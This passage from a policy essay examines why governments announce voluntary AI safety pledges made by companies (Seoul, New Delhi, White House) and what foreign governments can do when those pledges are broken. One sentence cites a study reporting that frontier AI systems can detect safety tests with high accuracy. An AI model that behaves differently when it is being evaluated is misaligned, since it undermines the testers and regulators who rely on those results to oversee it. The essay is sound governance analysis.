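He has not said what the agreement would contain, or whether it would bind governments or companies. Deciding whom it binds will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus. A text that creates an international inspector would need the consent of the United States, which has just spent its presidency arguing against new oversight bodies. A text that welcomes companies' promises would be far easier for the United States to accept, and Britain has experience of arranging one from the Seoul summit.

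The six companies have already agreed to external audits. As a middle option, Britain could ask the G20 governments to make sure these audits take place and to share the main findings with one another. This would require no new institution, and each government would have an obligation that the others could check.

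## What governments gain by offering company pledges

Britain would break with recent practice if it persuaded the G20 governments to ensure that company audits take place. In the six main cases since 2023, governments have seldom made any promises of their own about the companies' pledges.

| Text | Who drafted it | Who signed it | Who announced it | What the government itself undertook | What followed |
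|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Unclear | Seven American companies, then nine more by July 2024 | The Biden administration, which then took them to the G7 | An executive order in October 2023 that made developers report safety tests | Trump cancelled the order in January 2025; the companies' promises remain |
| G7 code, October 2023 | G7 governments, partly from the American text | No company | G7 leaders | Tools for monitoring how companies apply the code | The OECD launched a reporting framework in 2025, and 25 organisations had joined by May 2026 |
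| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies "in collaboration with" the hosts | 16 companies, later 20 | Britain and South Korea | Work with other governments on shared risk thresholds | Twelve companies published a safety framework; the shared thresholds have not appeared |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | CAICT, a state academy | 17 companies, later 22 | CAICT, which presented them in Paris and Shanghai | Nothing tied to the pledge | 18 companies described their practices; the 2026 chair's statement left the pledge out |
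| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Unclear | 11 to 13 companies, depending on the count | India's technology minister, with Modi on stage | A target of 100,000 graphics processors | Companies have until the 2027 summit to publish usage data |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Unclear | Six American companies | Trump | Nothing under the accord; separate talks with China | No known use abroad so far |

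Only the Biden administration openly followed up a company pledge with a legal duty on the same subject, and that duty lasted less than fifteen months. India promised chips, which did not match the companies' promise of data. The ministers in Seoul came close to matching the companies' promise, but they did not deliver the thresholds. Governments must therefore have had other reasons for presenting these pledges. Seven are plausible, though the cases support some much better than others.

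### Speed without a legislature

In mid-September 2026, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Trump needed only six companies to agree to his accord, and all six signed before the month ended.

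*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) helps to explain why offering company pledges appeals to a leader. It describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once, facing foreign governments at one and their own parliament, agencies and interest groups at the other. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set". A leader with a small win-set can sign very little, but this can help in bargaining, because "I could never get it accepted at home" is a good reason to refuse a concession.

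Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil, which Congress had stopped him and two earlier presidents from doing. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. The other leaders worried about whether Carter could deliver, and he worked hard to convince them. He eventually lifted the controls by administrative action, and his Bonn promise strongly influenced the debate inside his government.

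A company pledge changes whose consent a government needs at home. Putnam's term "ratification" covers anyone whose cooperation an agreement requires, such as labour unions that can wreck an austerity plan. For a company pledge, that means the companies' executives. The accord fits two predictions of this theory, that leaders who lack the votes in the legislature will turn to pledges and that the pledges will contain only what companies will accept.

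But a company's pledge does not create the pressure that, in Putnam's theory, helped Carter win the argument at home. Carter said in Bonn that each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver". A leader who presents a company's promise doesn't need to be as careful, because the leader has promised nothing. When Mistral failed to publish a safety framework, Britain and South Korea had not broken any commitment.

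The 2023 executive order is evidence against the idea that governments offer company pledges because pledges are faster than law. Biden imposed a legal duty just over three months after the first company pledge, without waiting for Congress. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reports that federal agencies completed all the actions due within 270 days on schedule. An administration that wants to act quickly can therefore go beyond voluntary pledges, at least where existing law gives it the power. Speed explains even less in China, where the government already had binding rules on generative AI when CAICT drafted its pledge.

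### A first draft for others to react to

The White House commitments gave the United States a finished text when the G7 had only a list of topics. Other governments added to the text and softened parts of it, but much of the American wording survived. This was probably a large gain from a three-page document. Without the commitments, American diplomats would have had to start from a proposal for regulation that Congress had not passed.

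In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered an explanation of why states often choose "soft" law. Hard law, as they define it, is binding, precise, and interpreted and applied by a third party. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. It is easier to agree on, requires states to give up less sovereignty, and lets them act while they are still unsure how a problem will develop. On this account, governments should have preferred soft texts like the G7 code in 2023, when GPT-4 was a few months old and nobody knew which rules would make sense a year later.

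Abbott and Snidal's explanation fits company pledges less well, because it concerns arrangements between states, and a company pledge places no obligation on any state. Uncertainty is a good reason for a government to promise something vague or temporary, but a weaker reason to promise nothing. Even a government that knows little about a technology can commit to funding tests, sharing results or reviewing its rules by a set date.

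The advantage of a first draft also seems to fade. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders' texts at the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though the OECD had just updated its reporting framework. The Trump administration could have offered its accord as a new draft, but is not known to have done so.

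### A result for the host

Hosts need results, but a summit's date is fixed long before anyone knows how much governments will agree on. Companies can be easier to persuade than governments. Wang and colleagues describe the AI summits as a key source of voluntary commitments. In Seoul, the company pledge let Britain and South Korea announce a "historic first" on the opening day, before the ministers had met. In New Delhi, it let Vaishnaw present an outcome two days before the declaration came out.

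New Delhi is the stronger example because India had chosen themes on which most governments had little to pledge. OpenAI could publish statistics on how people use ChatGPT, which no government could do, and its chief executive attended the summit. The promise required little of the companies and gave India something that no earlier summit had produced.

A host government with enough of its own to announce doesn't need a company pledge. In July 2026 China had a treaty and help for developing countries to announce, and its leaders left out the company commitments. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders in Évian. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented but list no company pledge among the results, so a host can show that it has involved companies without asking them to promise anything.

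### A seat in discussions of safety

China had the most to gain from offering a company pledge because it was not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In Paris, a CAICT vice president used the pledge to present Chinese industry as serious about safety. The audience knew the Seoul text and would recognise much of the pledge's content.

But China had been invited to Bletchley before any of its companies had made such a pledge, and the government signed the declaration there. China got its seat in Paris mainly through CnAISDA and the scientists behind it. CAICT has since found another way to join international discussions. At a United Nations AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, it launched an initiative calling on organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models, Tanner and colleagues report. An offer to work together on tests gives foreign specialists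 more reason to talk to CAICT than a list of companies does.

Companies also have seats on a new commission under the UN's telecommunications agency, where executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere and Google sit alongside heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Estonia. Those executives can make promises to foreign leaders directly, so their governments gain less by presenting the promises for them.

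### Putting off regulation at home and resisting it abroad

The accord is the best evidence that governments can point to a pledge in place of regulation in a political argument. Basu writes that it makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The signed accord makes that preference easier for the administration to defend.

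The accord could also help with the dispute over state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that would have let the federal government override those laws for three years. Members who want to stop California from regulating AI need to explain what would protect the public in the meantime. They could now point to the accord, though there is no evidence yet that any of them has.

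It is harder to show that a pledge delayed a law that would otherwise have passed. Trump already opposed AI legislation, and Congress was already stuck, before anyone signed the accord. Governments can also delay regulation without a pledge, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The July 2023 commitments had the opposite effect, since the Biden administration said its executive order had "built on" them. Ministers can use a pledge as an excuse not to legislate, but legislators can also copy it, and California's law now requires the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul.

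The American government has resisted regulation abroad mainly through joint texts with other governments. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement at a Washington summit on technology supply chains. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, favours an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, interpreted the New Delhi declaration as a sign of a global shift toward voluntary safety measures.

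Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that hard and soft law are often "antagonists", and that states sometimes create new soft law to counter existing hard law. The supply chain statement could serve that purpose against the EU's AI Act, though it may simply express what its signatories prefer. Company pledges have played at most a supporting role. An American official can cite them to argue that the EU regulates more than it needs to, but a European regulator can answer that five of the accord's six signatories had already promised much of the same in Seoul, and that some had not kept those promises.

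### Credit for national firms

South Korea listed Kakao and SK Telecom alongside Google and OpenAI in its Business Pledge, and India did the same for four small developers at the New Delhi summit. Both governments wanted foreign customers and investors to take these firms seriously, and listing them with the market leaders in front of the world's press was an inexpensive way to advertise them.

The American government had less need to advertise its firms but still claimed them as its own. In 2024 the White House described the first fifteen signatories of its commitments as "leading U.S. AI companies", although one of them, Cohere, is Canadian. The mistake is small, but it shows how readily a government can treat the firms on an official list as national assets.

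Britain is the exception, because it had hardly any companies of its own to advertise in Seoul. It did more than any other government to turn company pledges into an international practice, and gained a reputation as a convener instead. A government that promotes its own firms may also find that they do not stay loyal. In the 1990s, EU governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. By the early 2010s, many of the largest were lobbying for European oversight to replace national oversight (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015, *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*).

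### Denying responsibility when a firm fails

Abbott and colleagues wrote mainly about how governments act through others. A government can delegate a task to an agent that it pays, monitors and can dismiss. Or it can "orchestrate" by finding a willing organisation that already shares its aims and helping it with money, guidance or public endorsement, though it cannot command that organisation.

The choice between delegation and orchestration affects who gets the credit and the blame. Delegation makes it easier for a government to claim credit, because the agent visibly works for it. Orchestration makes it easier to avoid blame, because the government can say that the organisation acted on its own. With company pledges, governments have tried to do both. The White House said that it had "secured" the 2023 commitments and that the companies had "chosen" to make them. Outsiders don't know who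 wrote most of these texts, so either account is hard to disprove.

The Seoul commitments came closest to giving governments credit for company pledges without blame for failures. Britain and South Korea claimed credit in May 2024, and when eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework at the end of 2025, critics graded the companies. Trump would have much less room to deny responsibility if one of the six companies in his AI accord caused a disaster, because he signed the accord alongside them. "I signed it as president," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

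The theory also predicts that governments will orchestrate more often when they are democratic, when they lack the capacity to act directly, and when many people could veto a formal measure. The American cases fit these predictions, and so does Britain's position in Seoul, since it had little power over the American companies it wanted to influence.

Abbott and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to dislike giving up control, and the way China's pledge came about is consistent with that. They note that orchestration becomes closer to delegation when an industry association owes part of its authority to the state. The AIIA is such an association, since its secretariat is a state academy. The Chinese government could therefore keep its distance from the pledge while having much more influence over it than the White House had over its own.

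The authors also expect orchestration to fail when a task could seriously harm the willing party. Their example is the hired captains of Renaissance Italy, who avoided battles that might have destroyed their companies of soldiers. AI developers have behaved rather similarly. They did well on watermarks, but several have weakened their promises to pause a dangerous model, and pausing could lose them a product and a lead over their rivals.

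Trump obtained a voluntary accord in a month when AI safety dominated American technology policy. This contradicts, or at least complicates, the prediction that a government will insist on firm control over an issue it considers very important. Trump may have seen AI safety as important mainly because it threatened confidence in the industry, in which case an accord was a reasonable response.

The theory also needs adjusting for company pledges, because orchestration normally involves three parties: a government, an intermediary and a target whose behaviour the government wants to change. With these pledges, the companies are both intermediary and target. Abbott and colleagues mention a historical case with the same problem, in which early modern states relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes and had trouble taxing the notables themselves. They warn that orchestration can turn into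 "whitewashing", where a government pretends to govern and nothing happens. But they also argue that when firmer control isn't possible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all.

### Substitute, first step or supplement

Critics usually say that governments offer company pledges in place of their own obligations, which is true only if an obligation was realistically available. A pledge is a *substitute* when a government could have bound itself or its companies but relied on the promise instead. It is a *first step* when the government turns the promise into a duty, and a *supplement* when it accompanies duties that already exist or were coming anyway. A reasonable test is what the government did in the following two years, which is long enough to issue an order or pass a law and short enough for a link to the pledge to be plausible.

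The 2023 White House commitments were a first step. The executive order that followed just over three months later acknowledged that it built on them. By July 2025, however, the order was no longer in force and no federal law had replaced it, so the pledges had become a substitute for regulation under a president who had not obtained them.

The G7's 2023 code supplemented binding rules in the EU, where the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the Act became law in 2024. The code is closer to a substitute for such rules in Japan, whose 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers. Beyond the code, the G7 as a group added only monitoring.

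The 2024 Seoul commitments seem to have served different purposes for the summit's two hosts, South Korea and Britain. South Korea's legislature passed a framework law on AI that December, with risk management duties for developers of the largest models. Legislators had been working on AI bills before the summit, so the pledge probably supplemented regulation. Britain's government, elected in July 2024, promised to regulate the most powerful models but does not appear to have passed such a law by May 2026. The pledge therefore looks like a substitute for regulation in Britain, though the country's AI Safety Institute was a real public commitment to testing.

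The 2024 Chinese commitments supplemented rules that already required companies to register models and submit to security assessments. They could still prove to be a first step, as the AIIA's 2019 pledge was. This is doubtful for severe risk, where neither the 2024 commitments nor the known rules require much.

It is too early to classify the 2026 New Delhi commitments. They may never count as a substitute for legislation, because no one seems to have proposed a law on usage statistics or language testing that India could have passed instead.

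**White House accord, 2026.** The accord is only ten weeks old but looks most like a substitute for legislation. Duball calls it a "stopgap" until federal legislation, but its sponsor opposes that legislation. The accord allows for future laws, so a new Congress could still make it a first step toward them against the president's wishes. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that, days after the signing, the industry was preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. The November elections then strongly favored the Democrats. The law firm WilmerHale, in its advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

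In the two clearest cases of substitution, Britain after Seoul and the United States now, the governments had other options. The British government had a parliamentary majority. Trump could have used an executive order, and had signed one on frontier models in June. According to Tanner and colleagues, that order allows developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so the administration had considered compulsion and decided against it.

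### What companies know and control

Apart from the political gains above, governments may present company pledges simply because only the companies understand and control their models. A minister cannot promise that OpenAI will secure its model weights. On this view, a company pledge is the most informative thing a government can bring to a summit, because it comes from the people who will do the work.

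Britain had to wait for access to models after the Bletchley summit. Trump told reporters that outsiders would struggle to get into such complex systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that voluntary commitments cover the most capable AI systems in its sample but have the weakest institutional design. It also notes that these systems can detect safety tests with high accuracy. This makes testing harder for governments, though it must do the same for the companies.

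But a lack of knowledge cannot explain why governments leave so much to promises. Lawmakers require listed companies to have outside auditors without knowing how to keep those companies' books, and they could require the same of AI developers. Governments probably know more than the companies do about biological and nuclear weapons, and much of what they know is secret. Governments' control also depends partly on law. Chinese regulators see models before release because Chinese rules require it, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to models already on the EU market.

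Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **What happens as governments learn more.** If ignorance is the obstacle, governments with good testers should replace pledges with duties, or at least with promises of their own. By May 2026 the American government's testing centre had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Published accounts of the accord four months later give that centre no role.
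- **Which promises governments leave to companies.** Safety thresholds and internal controls require a developer's knowledge. Publishing a report or hiring an auditor does not. A government that leaves the second kind voluntary has some other reason.
- **What officials wrote at the time.** Drafts and cabinet papers could show whether ministers had a workable rule in front of them and set it aside because a pledge was ready, or asked for a rule and heard from their own experts that nobody could write one.

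The first two already count against the knowledge explanation in the American case of 2026. The explanation fits 2023 much better, when the British institute was new and few officials anywhere had tested a frontier model. Even then, it better explains why governments asked companies for promises than why they announced those promises as their own achievements.

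## What other governments receive

If the Kenyan government had based plans on the Seoul commitments and the French developer Mistral had then failed to publish its safety framework, Kenya could have complained to Britain, which had announced the pledge. But Britain would have owed Kenya nothing under international law.

### When a state answers for a company

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaks international law only through conduct that counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of existing law.

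The acts of a ministry or a police force count as the state's conduct, but those of a private company normally do not, even if the company is headquartered in the country and holds a government licence. Britain and France were therefore not responsible for Mistral's failure to publish a framework.

Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have applied this standard strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States controlled the operations in which they committed them. Asking OpenAI to publish a document falls far short of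 this standard.

China is a harder case, because a state academy drafted its pledge and state-owned telecoms firms were among the signatories. But the International Law Commission does not regard state ownership alone as enough to attribute a company's conduct to the state. The Chinese government would be responsible under Article 8 for DeepSeek skipping a test only if officials had directed or controlled that decision.

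Article 11 covers conduct that a state "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The classic example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran's leaders approved of the militants' actions and decided to keep the hostages, and the court held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state. The commission's commentary distinguishes adoption from mere support or endorsement. Rishi Sunak endorsed the Seoul pledge when he called it "concrete progress", but Kenya's complaint would be about the failure to keep the pledge, and Britain never adopted that failure as its own.

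Kenya would also need to find an obligation that Britain had breached, and no treaty requires Britain to make AI companies publish safety frameworks.

A government can, however, be responsible for its own failure to act. If a crowd storms an embassy and the police make no attempt to protect the building, the host government is responsible for the police's inaction, though not for the crowd's actions. States also have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other countries. If a company's model caused serious damage abroad and its home government had known of the danger and done nothing, the injured country might have a claim. That claim would not depend on a pledge, but a published safety framework describing the danger could make it harder for the government to argue that it did not know.

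### When a public statement binds a state

A government can create an obligation just by making a public statement. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said several times, including at press conferences and on television, that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The court held in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) that these statements bound France.

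The International Court of Justice reasoned that a public declaration, spoken or written, binds a state if the state intends it to, even if the state receives nothing in return and no other government accepts the declaration or replies to it. Other states may then rely on the declaration and require the state to respect it. But the court also called for a "restrictive interpretation" of statements that limit a state's freedom of action, so doubtful cases will probably favour the state that made the statement.

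Even a dramatic public statement may not legally bind a government. In 1975 Mali's president told a journalist that his government would accept a commission's ruling on a disputed border even if the line ran through Mali's capital. Judges decided in 1986 that this statement had not bound Mali, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted a binding obligation. Governments at a summit could also make a binding agreement if they wanted one, since they spend days negotiating texts and know how to write one that binds them.

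The content of the British announcement of 21 May 2024 does not come close to binding Britain, although a prime minister can bind the country and can do so through a press release. The UK government wrote that the two governments "have secured commitment" from the companies, which reports something they had already done. The announcement's statement about the future concerns the companies, which "will each publish safety frameworks". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that she was "continuing to galvanise other nations". South Korea's science minister said "we expect companies to implement effective safety measures", but expecting others to act does not limit the speaker's own freedom of action.

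Kenya would have had a much better argument if Sunak had declared that Britain would keep every frontier model off its market until the model's developer published a framework. The British state could have kept that promise, and the wording would have suggested that he meant it.

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves other governments in the same position, even though President Trump signed it. A deal between a government and companies is not a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that Iran's contract with a British oil company was also an agreement between the two countries.

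### A treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI shows what governments will accept in a binding text. The council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its online summary of the treaty lists duties to assess AI's risks to human rights and democracy, to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and to give people seriously affected by AI a way to complain. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research, and parties need not apply it to national security. It sets no thresholds for dangerous models.

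Every party must apply these rules to its public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 allows a party either to apply the treaty's principles and obligations or to take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The party must declare which it will do.

The second option can require fairly little of a party. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) writes that a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but need not pass a new law and may use "administrative and voluntary measures", such as industry agreements. A party may also amend its declaration at any time. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though judges and governments are likely to consult it.

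A government could therefore present a company pledge as part of how it complies with the convention. This would not make the pledge any more binding on the companies, but the government would have to defend its choice. The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties to review how members carry it out, and another member could ask there whether a voluntary promise was an appropriate response to the risk. No government had to answer that question about the Seoul commitments.

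Switzerland may be the first to test this approach. Participants at a government meeting on how to implement the treaty focused on options such as "voluntary commitment declarations by individual industries", according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Switzerland also plans a law on matters such as transparency and risk assessment. The draft is due for public consultation in spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM.

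### How governments bargained over Article 3

The choice in Article 3 was one of the most contentious issues in the talks. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the talks from interviews with participants. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default and to let each state opt out. The United States wanted it to exclude companies unless a state opted in.

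American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate the private sector, and the Biden administration did not want to act first. As Putnam's theory predicts, this constraint at home helped them bargain. Early in 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain were all threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

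The United States largely won. Hoxtell describes the final text as an opt-in and says the Commission obtained a requirement that states explain their approach to companies when they ratify. The arrangement allowed the United States to sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. "Opt-in" slightly understates the obligation, because a state that does not apply the treaty's detailed rules to companies must still address the risks they create. But the difference may be small in practice if voluntary measures are enough to meet that obligation.

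Companies seem not to have worried much about the treaty. Their attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after negotiators released a working draft in July 2023, when it was already fairly clear that the treaty would not impose direct obligations on them. Civil society groups pushed harder for strict terms, but the governments excluded all non-state participants from the group that drafted the text.

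### Who has signed and who has ratified

By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It was not in force, so no government could hold even the EU to it.

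| Government | Company pledge or code | Position on the convention, October 2026 | Declaration on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | G7 code | Ratified in May 2026 | Will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act |
| United States | White House commitments and accord | Signed in September 2024 | None |
| United Kingdom | Seoul commitments | Signed in September 2024 | None |
| Japan | G7 code | Signed in February 2025 | None |
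| South Korea | Seoul commitments | Not signed | None |
| China | AIIA commitments | Not signed | None |
| India | New Delhi commitments | Not signed | None |

Norway and Ukraine are the only other signatories to have made a declaration about companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other measures. The remaining signatories can still choose either approach when they ratify.

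Unlike the AI Act alone, the EU's declaration would give other countries grounds to object if the EU stopped addressing the risks from its companies. Japan, for example, could object if the treaty were in force and Japan were a party. It could not insist that the EU keep any particular article of the Act, because the EU is free to change its law and amend its declaration. The declaration also covers only AI that companies sell, supply or use within the EU, so a European model sold only in Nairobi would fall outside it.

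### What a government can do with a pledge

A foreign government that cannot enforce a pledge can still use the documents that come with it, which are probably the most useful thing it receives. An official in Nairobi can download the frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and G42, compare the dangers each company tests for and the point at which each says it would stop, and ask a company why its limit is higher than a competitor's. Before 2023 there was very little to compare. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, said in the UK government's Seoul announcement that government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of these models. The frameworks improve that visibility somewhat, although companies decide what to put in them.

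Pledges have also spread a common vocabulary. Officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Shanghai now discuss "thresholds" and "frameworks" for severe risks in roughly the same terms, which makes it easier to copy a rule or compare test results. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, called for more in the Seoul announcement, saying that thresholds need to be "interoperable" across companies and countries. This has not happened, though it would help governments that have few testers of their own.

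Contacts with companies are a less certain benefit. South Korea's minister hoped that companies would build "cooperative networks" with AI safety institutes, and a government with such an institute can use an introduction to a company's safety team. Most governments don't have one, and their main contact may be a company's sales staff, who are unlikely to know much about how the company tests its models for biological weapons risks.

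A government can also use a pledge to press the company that made it, for example by publicly asking why a promised document is missing. This works best on a company that wants something from the country, such as customers or permission to build a data centre.

A government that buys AI can make a company's pledge enforceable by copying it into the contract. If Kenya's health ministry required its chatbot supplier to publish a safety framework and follow it, the ministry could go to court if the supplier failed to do so. A supplier might refuse these terms, but it would have some difficulty justifying the refusal if it had already made the same promise publicly.

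### Is this too little to rely on?

Critics object that none of this is firm enough to plan around. If Kenya decides not to build a testing team because foreign companies have promised to test their own models, it suffers the consequences when they don't. Kenya has little reason to trust such promises, given the companies' record since Seoul.

Critics of the convention make a similar complaint. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, unanimously called the separate approach to companies a "significant loophole", because private firms develop and use many AI systems. It urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that Hoxtell cites, warned that leaving companies out would "send a dangerous signal". Their criticism has merit, because a treaty that lets a state meet its duties on OpenAI or Google with voluntary measures leaves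 much of the risk in place.

The usual reply is that stricter terms would have driven governments away. The negotiating history supports this. Five governments threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, got most of what they wanted, and then all signed. Many EU members, including France and Germany, had also preferred a treaty with wide participation to an ambitious one that few countries would join. Nonbinding texts attract far more governments. The New Delhi declaration had 92 endorsements within weeks, more than four times as many as the convention received in two years.

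That comparison is not entirely fair, because the convention requires respect for human rights and democracy, which would have kept some governments out no matter how lightly it regulated companies. Meta's choices also provide some evidence, since it signed the Seoul commitments but refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary but backed by the AI Act.

The five governments gave very little in exchange for the concession. The softer terms secured signatures, but by October 2026 none of the five had ratified the treaty or declared what it would do about companies, and it is unclear whether the terms will lead to obligations. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, and it had the least to change. Its officials knew throughout the talks that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty.

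The argument about participation is also weaker for company pledges than for treaties. It explains why Britain did not ask Zhipu or xAI to sign something enforceable in Seoul, but not why Britain promised so little itself. No company would have withdrawn if the British government had promised, say, to report each year on which signatories had kept their word. Binding rules also do not always need willing participants. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese developers that never agreed to them, because those developers want European customers. Kenya has less bargaining power, so it has more reason to value a pledge that many companies will sign.

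### After an election

International obligations bind the state, so they survive a change of government. France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, for example, bound later presidents. A political announcement does not bind later governments in this way. Sunak lost office less than two months after the Seoul summit, and the UK government's page now carries a notice that it dates from his administration. His successors could have ignored the pledge without breaking a promise, but they did not abandon it and even added four companies to the list.

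A company's pledge may survive an election better than a government's policy does, as the White House commitments of 2023 did. But a foreign government loses the official who cared about the pledge and had a reason to call the company. Companies also change, and a new chief executive can rewrite a safety policy without any parliament's approval.

Elections can also weaken treaty commitments, at least before ratification. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, two months before Trump won the presidency. A signature obliges a state not to undermine a treaty's purpose, but only until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. For now, the signature gives governments that were counting on American participation little more than the White House pledges do.

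### When the company is foreign to the government that announces it

Other governments have the most difficulty knowing where to take a complaint about a broken pledge when the government that announced it has no power over the company. If Japan had asked Britain in 2025 why Zhipu had no safety framework, British officials could have written to the company and perhaps removed it from the list, but they could not have ordered it to publish anything about models it develops in Beijing. The Chinese government could have given that order, but it had not announced the Seoul pledge or joined any of the government texts there.

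Most of the original signatories were American. The United States had endorsed the summit's declaration and made similar requests of its own companies, but it had not vouched for the Seoul list. A foreign government is better placed when a company's home government announces the pledge, as the White House did in 2023. The home government still has no legal obligation to the foreign government, but it can summon the company's managers and change the rules they work under, and it will find it embarrassing to claim that it has no control over the matter.

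The receiving government can also act directly against a foreign company that does business on its territory. It can make a safety framework a condition of sale, and a consumer protection agency may be able to treat an advertised promise as misleading if the company does not keep it. These powers are of little use against a model whose weights anyone can download. Zhipu publishes the weights of many of its models, so people in Kenya can run them on their own computers without buying anything from the company, and a government ban on those models would not reduce its sales there.
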